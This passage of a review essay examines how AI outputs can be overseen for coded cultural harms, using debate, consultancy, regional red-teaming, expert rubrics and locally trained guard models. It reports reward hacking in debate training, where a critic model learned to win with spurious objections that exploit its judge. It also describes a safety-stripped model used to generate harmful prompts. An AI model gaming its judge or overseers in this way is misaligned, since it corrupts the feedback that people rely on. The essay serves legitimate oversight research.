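*Navigating the Cultural Kaleidoscope* (Banerjee, Layek and colleagues, 2025) measures harm and reports much larger effects. On hostile questions about particular cultures, such as one that assumes Arab xenophobia, Mistral 7B gave harmful answers 72% of the time. Preference training cut this to 39% with one method and 2% with another. But models chose the preferred answers, and two models judged the results, with human experts consulted only when the two disagreed. Most of the questions were also openly offensive, so the experiment shows that a chatbot can learn to handle open hostility toward a culture, which is easier than recognizing a coded threat.

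Aakanksha and colleagues found that the choice of training examples matters too. Training on local harms alone worked best, cutting harmful answers to local prompts by 71% and to global prompts by 78%, compared with 59% and 66% for training on global harms alone. This suggests that work on local harms also protects users elsewhere. But GPT-4 counted the harmful answers, so these figures leave out any harm it missed.

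The experiment by Ali and colleagues isolates the raters' influence better, because men and women rated answers from the same set. Men rated the answers as 18% less toxic than women did, and models trained on men's ratings were 0.035 points more toxic. This effect appeared across seven models, but it was small compared with the reduction of 0.242 points from training on everyone's ratings. The result shows that a difference between groups of raters can carry over into a trained model. It is still unknown how large the effect would be if only one group recognized a coded threat.

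## Debate before a judge who lacks the background

A rater who has never heard of the Rift Valley evictions needs someone to tell her about them, and the AI system she is checking may be the best-informed source she can ask. But she can't rely on its account alone. In debate, one proposed solution, a second AI system argues against the first, which gives each an incentive to bring up whatever the other leaves out.

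### How debate and consultancy work

Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate in 2018. Details vary, but a typical debate has five steps:

1. Researchers take a question with two possible answers and assign one answer to each AI debater.
2. Both debaters write an opening argument, often at the same time so that neither has the advantage of replying.
3. They read each other's arguments and respond, usually for a few rounds.
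4. The judge, who may be a person or a weaker model, reads the transcript and picks an answer or gives each one a probability.
5. If the debate is part of training, the debater whose answer the judge favored gets the higher reward.

The debaters try to win, and nobody expects them to be fair. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), Michael, Mahdi and colleagues told their AI debaters never to concede.

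In consultancy, a single AI system, the consultant, argues for one answer, and the judge can usually question it before deciding. Researchers often assign the consultant the wrong answer half the time, so a judge who always believed it would score 50%. In a variant called open consultancy, the consultant chooses which answer to argue for, which is closer to how people use a chatbot. Comparing debate with consultancy shows how much the opponent contributes.

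The case for debate rests on the idea that lying is harder than refuting a lie. A false conclusion needs a false step somewhere in its support, and the opponent can point to that step. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) discusses recursive debates, in which the debaters break a hard problem into simpler ones. If they continue until they reach a question simple enough for the judge to answer, she can decide the debate without understanding the whole argument.

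Debate requires a judge who can check the final point in dispute. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* points out that the original proposal left open whether people would be good enough judges.

### An invented debate about the "spots"

Suppose the developer asks a rater in Toronto whether draft A, which calls for getting rid of the "madoadoa", would threaten anyone in Eldoret. One AI system, the accuser, has to argue that it would, and the other, the defender, that the line is harmless.

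The defender begins by citing a dictionary that defines the word as spots or blemishes. The accuser replies with the word's history in the Rift Valley and quotes the testimony about "uprooting" the "spots". The defender can't deny the quotation, so it argues that the testimony describes events of more than thirty years ago, and that Linturi said he had meant only certain politicians. The accuser answers that a crowd in Eldoret would still hear the older meaning, and the defender insists that it wouldn't.

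| Claim | How the judge can check it |
|---|---|
| The word means spots or blemishes | A Swahili dictionary |
| A witness linked it to calls for "uprooting" people | The quoted testimony |
| Violent evictions followed in 1992 | Dated news reports |
| The senator said he meant politicians | A news report of his statement |
| A crowd in Eldoret today would hear a threat | Nothing she can look up settles it |

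The debate has already helped her a lot. Working alone, she would probably have approved the draft without suspecting she was missing anything. An opponent with an incentive to object gives her a reason to doubt. The students who misjudged the Korean comment about "pro-Japanese collaborators" never had one. This may be the best argument for expecting debate to work on cultural harms.

However, the dispute ends on the word's connotation, and the judge has to trust one of two confident systems about that. She could decide that any word with such a history is too dangerous. That would be right for this draft, but the accuser could cite the same history against an advertisement for laundry detergent. To know when the history matters, she would need to know how people in Eldoret use the word now.

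A newer code would be harder still. Suppose that last month people in one town began calling a minority "the umbrellas". No dictionary or newspaper records this, so the accuser can only assert it, while the defender can truthfully say there is no published evidence. A judge who sensibly demands evidence will side with the defender, and she will systematically make the same mistake with every code too new or too local for anyone to have written about it.

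Judges seem to rely on what they can check. Khan, Hughes and colleagues surveyed the people who had judged debates for *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), and 81% of the 16 who replied said they relied mostly on quotations. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with debates about detective stories, in which people who cited physical evidence to explain their verdicts were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for those who cited other things. Relying on such evidence works well when it contains the answer, but less well when judges need to know how a phrase sounds to people who live somewhere else.

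The debaters also have to know about the code. Researchers often use two copies of one model as debaters, and if that model has never seen "the umbrellas" used as code, neither side will mention the second meaning, and the judge will read a well-argued debate about only the literal one.

### Debates over a hidden text

The results of debate experiments fit this distinction between evidence and trust. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer et al., 2026) recounts that short debates in the first experiments did not significantly improve people's answers to reading comprehension questions. Results improved in later experiments, where the debaters could read and quote a text that the judge could not see. In this setting, Khan and colleagues found that debates between stronger models helped weaker judges, but that stronger consultants in consultancy made judges less accurate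 because judges agreed with them more often.

The advantage of debate shrank when judges could read the text themselves. In another set of experiments from 2024, also led by Zachary Kenton, debate without hidden information did not consistently beat judges who answered on their own. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal suggest in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) that some of the earlier gains came from debaters finding evidence for the judge rather than helping her reason about it.

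Cultural knowledge is partly like the hidden text in the reading experiments. The rater in Toronto hasn't read the testimony about the "spots", but a debater can quote it to her. However, the hidden story in those experiments also contained the answer, while no document records how a crowd will react to a speech it hasn't heard yet.

Debate has also helped on some contested factual questions. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), Rahman, Issaka and colleagues had people judge claims about COVID-19. Among people who held mainstream beliefs, accuracy rose from 64.2% to 71.1% after a debate but fell from 63.4% to 55.9% after a consultancy. Consultancy also made more of these people surer of wrong answers. For people who began as skeptics, the two methods produced similar results. However, published evidence existed for nearly anything a judge might want to check on these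 topics.

### When a weaker judge gains from a critic

Elasky and colleagues studied when debate helps a judge that already has all the information. One model wrote a solution to a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle. A second copy, the critic, assessed whether the solution was correct and gave reasons. A weaker judge model then labeled the solution correct or incorrect. In the consultancy version, the first model defended its answer without a critic.

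The researchers tried five pairs of debaters and judges, and scored the judges by averaging F1 for the correct and the incorrect solutions. Debate raised this score by 14 to 16 points in three pairs, although one of these gains was only 7 points with a simpler prompt. It made no significant difference in the other two pairs. Where debate helped, it was mainly because judges accepted wrong solutions less often, with the rate of such mistakes falling by 7 to 10 points.

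In the successful pairs, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked what the critic said. In the unsuccessful pairs, the critic had no clear advantage, and the judges checked much less once they had a critique to read, as if they only needed to summarize it. Five pairs are too few to establish a rule, as Elasky and colleagues acknowledge, but the explanation is plausible.

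A critic that knows Kenyan history could easily meet the first condition, but the second is harder. A judge can test a claimed bug by running through the program with the critic's example. She has no similar test for the claim that a phrase sounds threatening, so she has to rely on the critic's testimony.

More encouragingly for cultural cases, removing the later rounds of argument made no measurable difference, so most of the benefit came from a single independent critique. If the same is true of "madoadoa", a developer might need only one informed objection to each draft, which would take much less work than a full debate.

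### Letting the two systems agree

*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution* drops the rule that each side must keep defending its answer. Two strong models look for the exact point on which they disagree, examine it, and may change their minds. A weaker judge model then gives the final answer. The researchers tested this on 620 expert-level exam questions for which one of the two models had started with the right answer and the other with a wrong one. Average accuracy was:

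| Help for the judge | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 19.6% |
| Debate | 49.2% |
| Separate arguments from both models | 57.0% |
| Collaborative discussion | 62.1% |

In the debates, the judges did about as well as if they had chosen between the two models' answers at random. Accuracy was higher when the models collaborated, but the judges contributed very little. The two models nearly always agreed, and one of the judges accepted the agreed answer in 605 of 607 cases, whether it was right or wrong. The better model in each pair had started with the right answer about 65% of the time on average, so a judge who knew which model to trust could have done slightly better by ignoring the discussion and taking that model's first answer.

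The protocol assumes that the models are honest and competent, so it would suit a chatbot that drafts a dangerous speech through ignorance better than one that is trying to deceive. But a discussion can only begin if the models disagree, and the test left out every question on which they gave the same answer. If both models take the "spots" to be harmless, there will be no discussion, and a judge who accepts their agreement will approve the draft.

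### Using debate in training

These experiments used debate to help judges reach verdicts, but Kenton and colleagues used it to train a model, which is the purpose that matters most for draft A. They started from reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which a judge model supplies the rewards instead of people. The model being trained tends to learn what the judge wrongly accepts, a problem called reward hacking, so its rewards keep rising while its work gets worse.

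The researchers trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash model on mathematics problems, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as the judge. They knew the correct answers but used them only for measurement. When the judge saw only the solutions, it became steadily worse at telling right answers from wrong ones as training went on. When they also trained the same model to write critiques for the judge, the judge stayed accurate for much longer. The model's best accuracy was 74.7% with debate and 72.6% without it, compared with 77.3% for training on the correct answers. With debate, accuracy also held up after its peak, which is more useful because a developer without an answer key can't tell when to stop training.

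In early runs of the method, the critic learned to win on almost every problem, including those with correct solutions, until the researchers limited critiques to 150 words. They note that this limit can prevent clear explanations. A wrong step in a calculation may take two sentences to explain, but the Knin cartoon would be hard to explain in 150 words to someone who has never heard of Operation Storm.

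Wells and colleagues ran a similar experiment, which Kenton and colleagues discuss. Solutions became more accurate, but the critic learned to exploit the judge with spurious objections, so debate training doesn't reliably prevent reward hacking. Both experiments used mathematics, where each objection is either valid or not.

### An experiment with 507 human judges

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) ran the largest recent test with people, reported in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. They chose ten scientific and technological subjects that most people know little about, such as mirror life (hypothetical organisms built from mirror images of natural molecules). For each, they wrote ten pairs of statements, each with one true and one false. In one pair, the statements were that American policy in the 1970s limited an existing market for supersonic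 flight, and that it supported exploratory research into whether such aircraft were possible.

Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated each pair, with three turns each and up to 100 words per turn. The 507 participants had English as their first language and were not experts. They were divided among five conditions, and about half of those in each condition began with a false general belief about the subject, for instance that supersonic aircraft had never existed. Each person chose a statement, read one debate or took part in one consultancy, and chose again. In two conditions they then discussed the question with other people or with two AI models. The shares of correct answers were:

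| Condition | Before | After debate or consultancy | After discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% | – |
| Debate, then a question on a related point | 50.6% | 58.4% | – |
| Consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% | – |
| Debate, then discussion among people | 52.0% | 63.0% | 62.2% |
| Debate, then discussion with two models | 50.5% | 54.3% | 57.1% |
| Debate, majority vote | 43.1% | 62.5% | – |
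| Debate, vote weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% | – |

After correction for the number of tests, only the improvements in the first row and the two voting rows were statistically significant. Consultancy produced no gain.

The result is encouraging, but less precise than one would expect from the total of 507. The percentages in the first row fit a group of 92 people, of whom 38 were right before the debate and 53 afterward. This group happened to start 10 points below the consultancy group, so it had more room to improve. The two groups' final scores differed by about 9 points, which chance could easily produce with groups of this size. Accuracy also rose after debate in every other condition, which makes a real effect more likely.

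The voting results came from regrouping the answers of people in two of the debate conditions, so they aren't independent evidence. Before the debates, these people were individually right slightly less than half the time, so voting made the results a little worse, as Condorcet's theorem predicts. After a debate, they were individually right about 61% of the time, and weighted voting raised that only to 65%, so most of the improvement came from the debates.

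More confident judgments were more often right, so giving confident people more weight helped. About 28% of the judgments after a debate came with a confidence of at least 85 out of 100, and three-quarters of these were right. The same weighting might hurt when the case involves a coded insult, since an outsider who has looked up "spots" may be very confident that the word is harmless. People who were less confident before a debate seemed to gain slightly more from it, though this difference was not statistically significant. If it is real, debate would help least with the errors that outsiders don't suspect.

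All the questions were about science or technology and had definite answers, so they were more like asking what people called the Kikuyu in 1992 than asking what a crowd would hear today. Carro and colleagues wrote the statements themselves, without having experts verify them, and chose structurally simple questions. Their experiment is good evidence that debate can correct people's false beliefs about unfamiliar facts, but it doesn't show whether debate can teach them the connotations of an unfamiliar word.

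### Judge models in the same debates

Carro and colleagues also gave the debates to judge models. Without instructions about what to believe, six of the models scored as follows:

| Judge model | Before debate | After debate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% |
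| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Only the rise for GPT-5.2 and the fall for Gemma, a very small model, were statistically significant. Most of the models could already answer correctly without a debate, so a debate could help them little and could lead them to switch to wrong answers.

To imitate judges with mistaken beliefs, the researchers instructed models to hold true or false general beliefs about each subject. Debate then raised accuracy from 50.3% to 60.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 53.8% to 60.9% for GPT-4o, but hardly changed it for three other models. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 13.1% to 8.1% when it had been given a false belief. These results are hard to interpret because the researchers also told the models to change their minds if the arguments were good enough, and because a model playing someone who has never heard of supersonic aircraft still has the facts from its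 training.

A judge model that already knows about "madoadoa" may gain nothing from a debate about it. A more useful test would use words that the debaters know and the judge doesn't.

### What the overseers already knew

When people with AI help outperform the AI, the method of oversight may not be the reason. In the sandwiching trial by Bowman and colleagues, participants with a chat model did better on the exam questions than the model did alone. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, reanalyzed the data and found that participants who exchanged more than one message with the model were less likely to get these questions right. Longer conversations should have helped if cross-examining the model had exposed its mistakes.

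Recchia and colleagues suggest that a simpler strategy could explain some of the success, with participants answering for themselves when they knew the answer and otherwise trusting the model. This works as long as people know things the model doesn't, so it will work less well as models learn more. The evidence is indirect, since people may also have had longer conversations about harder questions.

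For their own first study, the researchers chose subjects that participants would know little about: law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. The model had answered 75% of the questions correctly. The 192 participants, who knew that it was usually but not always right, reached only 71% after consulting it. Half of them first read the model's arguments for both answers, which is roughly a one-round debate. This didn't significantly improve their overall accuracy, but they were more accurate on the questions the model had got wrong, where oversight matters most. The researchers had not planned this comparison.

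In a second study, 106 people had about 20 minutes per question to do online research. Everyone saw the model's answer, and half also received its suggestions for what to investigate. The suggestions didn't help (73% accuracy with them, 74% without). In both groups, research made people more confident in the model's answers even when those answers were wrong. This looks like confirmation bias, the tendency to favor information that supports what people already believe.

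A rater who has been told that draft A is harmless could make the same mistake. If she looks up "madoadoa" and finds "spots", she has found support for the wrong answer and may defend it more firmly. It would probably be safer to show her the case against the draft before she does any research.

The reanalysis also affects how to choose judges for a cultural experiment. A rater from Eldoret who watched the debate about the "spots" would probably reach the right verdict, but she could have done so without the debate. Counting her among the judges would make debate look more effective than it is.

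### Two models discussing etiquette

*Multiple LLM Agents Debate for Equitable Cultural Alignment* (Ki, Rudinger and colleagues, 2025) reports the experiment closest in subject matter. It used about 2,600 short stories about etiquette in 75 countries. For each story, the task was to decide whether the characters' behavior followed a local norm, broke it, or did neither. Two small models answered separately, commented on each other's answers, and then answered again. If they still disagreed, a larger model decided.

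The seven small models averaged about 67% on their own, and pairs of them averaged 76% with discussion and the tie-breaker. The improvement was fairly even across groups of countries. Different models often made different mistakes, so each could correct some of the other's.

Despite the title, the models solved problems jointly rather than debating in the sense Irving and his co-authors proposed. Both were trying to find the correct answer, and neither had to defend an assigned one. They also didn't have to persuade an uninformed judge. The larger model that settled disagreements scored 79% alone, so it was better informed than most of the pairs it judged.

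The researchers also put the relevant norm in the prompt. Without it, the small models averaged about 49%, so being told the norm helped them more than discussing it did. For "madoadoa", that would be like telling both debaters and the judge at the start what the word meant in 1992. The experiment didn't test whether the models would notice that there was a norm to look up, and polite behavior is a much milder subject than ethnic threats. The experiment does show that models can help one another apply cultural knowledge once they have it.

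### Shared errors and diverse juries

As in other kinds of training, random mistakes do less damage than systematic ones. If the judge misunderstands one argument in five, with errors that favor neither side, the honest debater will still win more often than it loses, so training will still reward honesty overall.

A debater can learn to rely on a judge's systematic errors. If judges always discount claims about connotation that lack a published source, the defender of a coded insult will win whenever the code is undocumented. Training will then reward this wrong defense, even if neither system lied. According to Carro and colleagues, Voudouris, Witte and Akata showed more generally in 2026 that systematic errors by judges could let a dishonest debater win. People do have such weaknesses. In the detective experiment, Liu and colleagues shifted the verdicts of 369 judges by an average of 8.6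 points through factors unrelated to the truth.

Voudouris and co-authors suggested replacing the single judge with a diverse jury, whose members would not all make the same mistake. The results so far support diversity more than size. The best jury of three models in *SLMJury* (2026) was right 89.61% of the time, barely more than the best single judge (89.55%), because the strongest judges shared most of their mistakes. Carro and colleagues found no significant benefit from increasing their panels from three judge models to seven.

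Discussion among the jurors can also affect accuracy. In Carro and colleagues' panels of seven identical models, discussion after the debate lowered accuracy slightly, from 50.9% to 48.1%, which could be chance. In panels of seven that mixed models and personas, it raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3%. Ideally, a minority juror with the right answer would keep it and persuade the others. But in the panels of identical models, correct minority jurors gave up their answer 16.5% of the time, while incorrect ones adopted the right answer only 8.6% of the time. In the mixed panels, these rates were 11.1% and 27.8%. The researchers varied the models and personas together, so they can't tell which made the difference.

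To judge a cultural harm, a jury needs members who differ in what they know about the culture. Twelve people from Toronto could differ in age, politics and profession without any of them knowing what "madoadoa" can mean. Adding one person from Eldoret would help only if the others listened to her before voting, since they could otherwise outvote her twelve to one. The jurors could also ask her how a crowd would understand the word, and then might not need the two AI systems to argue about it.

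### The missing experiment

No published experiment appears to have had outsiders judge a debate about a culturally embedded harm. The closest experiments tested either unfamiliar facts with human judges or cultural norms without an uninformed judge. Researchers could combine the two designs fairly easily.

Researchers could use the texts already suggested for testing judge models, a mix of real coded threats and harmless uses of the same words, with each text judged by community readers. The main test would use only texts the readers agreed on, because a debate can't be scored without an accepted answer. Half of the codes should have a clear explanation in a dictionary, news report or court record, and half should have none.

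The judges would be people from elsewhere who did not recognize the codes. Each would give a verdict on one text, and then give another after one of four kinds of help:

- time to search online
- a consultancy
- a debate
- a short note from a community reader stating the missing fact

The search condition would show whether debate does more than prompt people to look something up. The note would show how well outsiders can do when they have the fact and don't have to decide which debater to believe.

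Before the debates, the researchers should ask the debaters what each code means. Otherwise, a failure could mean either that the debaters didn't know the code or that they knew it but didn't convince the judges. Asking the judges what the text means before asking for a verdict would also separate those who understood it from those who only trusted the more confident debater.

The experiment would need to be larger than Carro and colleagues' debate condition. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 50% accuracy after consultancy and 65% after debate, it would need about 170 judges in each group. Testing documented and undocumented codes separately would double that number. Experimenters should also count missed harms and false alarms separately, since debate could reduce missed harms by making judges suspicious of everything.

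If the argument about checkable evidence is right, debate should help considerably with documented codes and much less with undocumented ones. A large improvement on the undocumented codes would be more interesting, because it would mean that outsiders can somehow tell which of two AI systems is right about a connotation they cannot look up. The researchers would then need to find out how.

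## Ways to supply the missing knowledge

The rater in Toronto could skip the debate and ask someone from Eldoret what the "spots" are. This is hard to do for millions of outputs and for every community that uses the system. Developers have tried bringing community readers into testing, sending them selected cases, and recording what they know in a rubric or training set. Most of these methods work only after someone has noticed that something needs explaining.

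### Red-teaming by people from the region

Red-teamers try to make a system misbehave so that its developer can fix the fault. In November 2024, Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) brought together 54 experts in fields such as linguistics and sociology to red-team four language models for cultural bias. The experts came from China, India, Indonesia, Japan, Malaysia, Singapore, South Korea, Thailand and Vietnam.

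According to IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge Evaluation Report* (2025), the experts first met online to list the biases they knew from home and vote on which mattered most. An outsider would probably have missed some of the biases they chose. India's experts put caste first, South Korea's added physical appearance, and Vietnam's added prejudice against the young.

The experts then questioned the models in English and in a regional language, posing as ordinary users. They flagged any response that seemed biased and gave a reason, and an annotator accepted or rejected each flag. Annotators accepted 1,335 of 2,209 flags, and 86% of the accepted ones took a single prompt. A later online round with 308 people from seven countries added another 1,887.

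One participant asked the model for a conversation among three Singaporean prisoners convicted of gambling, drunkenness and drug use, and asked it to give them suitable names. The model named the gambler Kok Wei, the drunk Siva and the drug user Razif. A Singaporean sees that the model gave a Chinese, an Indian and a Malay man each the vice that a local stereotype assigns to his group, while an outsider sees only plausible names.

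Annotators accepted 67% of the flags in regional languages but only 49% of those in English. IMDA takes this, with some caveats, as a sign that the models' safeguards are weaker outside English. The gap may also reflect who judged the flags. An annotator proficient in the language judged each country's regional flags, while staff connected with IMDA judged the English flags from all nine countries. A Korean expert's complaint in English about a stereotype from Jeolla therefore went to an official in Singapore, who may not have recognized the stereotype. Having both kinds of annotator judge the same flags would show how much this mattered.

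The red-teaming exercise can't show how often the models are biased, because participants earned points for finding faults and nobody counted the acceptable responses. The points also gave them a reason to flag doubtful cases. Some of the flagged prompts forced the model to say which of two groups was more likely to commit a crime, and it may have picked the first one named. Another flagged response suggested cities in Bihar for a man from Bihar who was looking for a partner. The red-teamer objected that this left out other regions, although many Indians do look for a partner from their own region.

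IMDA found annotation the hardest part of the project. Suitable people were difficult to find, and even with a shared guide they disagreed about what counted as bias. The next edition, IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2026), avoided this problem by having more than 80 participants from 14 countries try to extract protected data from apps instead of looking for bias. A participant either obtained the secret or didn't, so nobody had to judge whether a response was harmful. But the results can't be used to tell whether cultural bias has fallen since 2024.

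### Sending cases to a community reader

A company could let its usual overseers handle most cases and send the rest to a community reader. It might send posts on which it predicts insiders and outsiders will disagree, as the Chicago researchers proposed, or posts with a reference its overseers can't explain.

Park and colleagues tested a version of this with 171 Korean comments that depended on local culture. Three copies of GPT-4o judged each comment. If they all agreed, their verdict was final, and otherwise three people voted on it. The results were:

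| | Comments | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models agreed | 143 | 112 | 31 |
| Models split, people decided | 28 | 21 | 7 |

This cut the human workload by 84%, but 31 of the 38 errors were in comments that no person saw, so the rule for choosing which comments to send mattered more than who received them. The people were graduate students from Indonesia and Germany. Even if Korean readers had replaced them and judged all 28 comments correctly, overall accuracy would have risen only from 78% to 82%.

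The three Korean annotators had disagreed about 17 of the 31, so those were hard for anyone. On the other 14, the annotators all agreed, and all three models gave the opposite answer.

Mixing models from different companies didn't solve the problem. A panel of GPT-4o, Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 1.5 agreed less often than three copies of GPT-4o, and when it did agree, it was right only 72% of the time, compared with 75% for the three copies. These models are old, but *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) describes a similar problem with a newer mix of judges. On cultural questions, the agreement between five judges from different companies and people about the quality of answers was 88% of the level among people themselves, but only 58% and 66% on two more subjective criteria. The paper therefore warns against treating consensus among judge models as evidence that people would agree.

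A rule based on unexplained references would have a similar gap. Like the "I don't know" option in the earlier Korean study, it would catch an unfamiliar name but not "spots", because an overseer who doesn't realize anything is missing has no reason to send the case on.

Two other rules don't rely on the overseer's doubts. A company could route cases by place and occasion, for instance by sending every campaign speech meant for the Rift Valley to a reader from there. It could also have community readers check a random sample of the drafts that its overseers approved. If one approved draft in 200 contains a coded threat, a reader who checks 600 of them has a 95% chance of seeing at least one:

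1 − 0.995⁶⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95

One discovery can be very useful, because the company can then search all its other drafts for the same word. But the reader will spend nearly all their time on harmless speeches, and would need to sample about 30,000 drafts to find, with the same confidence, a code that appears in one in 10,000.

### Rubrics written by local experts

A rubric is a list of criteria with points attached. An expert writes it once, and a judge model can then apply it thousands of times. OpenAI's *Introducing IndQA* (2025) describes a large rubric-based test of how well models understand Indian culture, with 2,278 questions on ten subjects in 12 languages, including English and Hinglish, a mixture of Hindi and English. The 261 experts who wrote and reviewed the questions included journalists, poets, a dictionary editor and a chess grandmaster.

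For each question, experts supplied an ideal answer and a list of criteria for what a response should include or avoid, with more points for more important criteria. A model checks whether a response meets each criterion, and the score is the points earned divided by the points available. OpenAI kept only questions that most of its strongest models had failed.

IndQA tests knowledge and reasoning about culture, but its method could be adapted to test for harm. A Kenyan expert might write the criterion "Does not call for removing 'madoadoa', a word used for communities that were driven out of the Rift Valley." A judge could apply it without having heard of the evictions. OpenAI's announcement gives no figure for how often IndQA's grader agreed with the experts.

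In *Benchmarking Frontier LLMs on Arabic Cultural and Sociolinguistic Knowledge*, Abdoli, Al-Sumaidaee and colleagues (2026) measured agreement between human experts and judge models. Egyptian and Iraqi experts wrote 103 questions with rubrics and graded 302 answers from three models. Five judge models then applied the same rubrics without seeing the experts' verdicts.

One question asked what Iraqis call the 25,000 and 10,000 dinar banknotes. Iraqis use nicknames based on the notes' colors, red and green. Muse Spark, a model from Meta, gave the wrong nicknames and invented an origin for them. It earned none of the 37 available points and lost 26 for errors, so it scored −70%.

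The best judge, GPT-5.4, differed from the experts' scores by an average of 10 percentage points, and the worst by 13. Four of the five were too lenient on average. All five were less accurate on cultural questions than on linguistic ones, by 2 to 5 points.

These results are fairly good, but the judges had more help than they would get in practice. The experts read each answer first, then wrote penalties for the errors they had found in it. For example, the judge of the banknote answer was told that presenting "quarter" as the name of the 25,000 note was an error, and only had to confirm that the answer did so. Nobody will have described the errors in a new answer. A rubric written last year would cover "madoadoa" but not a code that people started using last month.

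A rubric also turns one expert's opinion into a rule. Only one expert graded each of the 302 answers, and the Egyptian experts were more lenient than the Iraqi ones. Muse Spark averaged 64% on Egyptian cultural questions and −23% on Iraqi ones, and Abdoli and colleagues can't tell how much of that gap comes from the graders. When the subject is ethnic violence, the expert may belong to one side. A supporter of the senator could know what "madoadoa" means and still write a rubric that excuses it. Having people from both sides write the criteria would help, although they may not agree on a final version.

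Judges vary a great deal in how well they apply a rubric. In *CURE* (2025), a test of cultural reasoning, a judge's scores on 400 responses correlated with those of trained annotators at 0.72 to 0.81. The largest group of serious disagreements (38%) concerned distinctions between subgroups. *Do Language Models Understand Igbo Culture?* (2026) reports much less consistent results for Igbo, a language spoken mainly in Nigeria. Its judge, Gemini 2.0 Flash, agreed closely with a human rater on one of four criteria (weighted kappa 0.83) but barely better than chance on two others (0.11 and 0.10). On one of those two, the human's average score was 0.05 and the judge's was 0.57. A company that checked only the first criterion could therefore have overestimated the judge's reliability on the others.

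### Guard models trained for a place

Another option is to train the knowledge into the guard model. Two recent projects took nearly opposite approaches to finding the data.

Joshi, Paul and colleagues (2025), in *CultureGuard*, used no community readers. The team, at the chipmaker Nvidia, started from an English safety dataset. One language model picked out the examples tied to a particular culture, and another rewrote them for each target culture. Google Translate then put the text into eight languages, including Arabic, Hindi and Thai. The average F1 for detecting harmful text, across several multilingual tests, rose as follows:

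| Training data | F1 (out of 100) |
|---|---|
| English predecessor | 64.2 |
| Translated | 81.7 |
| Culturally adapted, then translated | 82.8 |
| Final version, with extra examples and filtering | 84.2 |

Translation produced most of the improvement, and cultural adaptation added only about one point. In one adaptation, a request for another "Jew joke" became a request for a "Sardar joke", which is about Sikhs. Such adaptation moves a familiar harm to a new target, but it can't produce examples of harms that have no English counterpart.

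The quality checks also make it harder to capture harms that depend on local meaning. A jury of models labeled each adapted text, and the researchers kept the text only if its label matched the original's. If a sentence was harmless in America but threatening in its new setting, the jury would either label it harmful, and the researchers would discard it, or label it safe, and they would keep it with the wrong label. Joshi and colleagues acknowledge that their method may miss harms specific to one culture.

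Chu, Wang and Huang (2026), in *TWGuard*, started from what people in Taiwan had actually written. The researchers, at the laboratories of Chunghwa Telecom, used conversations with a Taiwanese chatbot and post titles from PTT, a popular online forum. At least two annotators judged each of the posts selected for review. The researchers then trained Meta's Llama Guard 3 on about 16,000 examples and tested it on 665 others:

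| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| F1 | 0.676 | 0.965 |
| Recall | 56% | 94% |
| Missed harms (of 133) | 58 | 8 |
| False alarms (of 532) | 14 | 1 |

About 69% of the harmful prompts the original model missed were phrased as casual questions, a common style on Taiwanese forums. One example was a question about how many more years it would take for homosexuals to die out now that they could marry. Local data also helped reduce false alarms. A strict setting of Alibaba's Qwen3Guard flagged 21 harmless prompts, 18 of them about politics, which people in Taiwan discuss freely. A version of TWGuard trained on about 1,100 examples did almost as well as the full one, so a small community might be able to build its own model.

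However, general-purpose moderation tools chose which posts the annotators read. The "safe" examples came from posts that these tools scored as low in toxicity, so a coded insult that the tools missed could count as safe in both the training data and the test. The 94% recall applies to harmful text that the tools flagged or that a model wrote on request. This selection probably also made the test easier, because the safe posts were clearly safe. On ToxicChat, a separate collection of real conversations, F1 rose only from 0.54 to 0.65. Having annotators read a random sample of the low-scoring posts would show how much the tools missed.

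The work is also hard on the people who do it. To get more harmful examples, Chu and colleagues used a model with its safety training removed to write three harmful variants of each of 882 harmless prompts. Annotators had to read all of the variants, about 2,650 texts, and kept 633. For threats like the one in Eldoret, the person best able to recognize the danger is often one of the people being threatened. A trained guard can later spare readers some of this by handling known insults itself, but people have to read those insults before it can be trained.

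### Panels that weight raters by background

When only one rater on a panel knows a code, a majority vote discards what that rater knows. In 2022 Mitchell Gordon and colleagues proposed an alternative called jury learning, in which a system learns to predict how each rater in a dataset would judge a comment. The developer decides who sits on the jury, for example by reserving half the seats for members of the group a comment is about, and the system combines the jurors' predicted verdicts.

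An example shows why weighting can help. Suppose again that 5% of posts contain a coded threat. Outsiders flag 20% of the threats, a community reader flags 80%, and both flag 5% of the harmless posts. If the community reader flags a post and four outsiders don't, a majority vote would approve it.

The community reader's alarm is 0.8 ÷ 0.05, or 16, times as likely for a threat as for a harmless post. An outsider's approval is 0.8 ÷ 0.95, or 0.84, times as likely, so it is hardly evidence at all. If the raters' errors are independent, the odds of a threat are multiplied by

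16 × 0.84⁴ ≈ 8

which raises the probability from 5% to about 30%. That is too low to delete the post but high enough to ask a second community reader, whose alarm would raise it to about 87%.

These weights depend on what each rater knows, and background is only a rough guide to that. *Seeing Hate Differently* (2025) argues that no single cultural factor explains how people perceive hate, and models combinations of backgrounds instead. It names sparse data as a major obstacle. The earlier study of AI-generated images averaged only 21 raters per combination of age, gender and ethnicity. Adding religion and region would leave many combinations empty.

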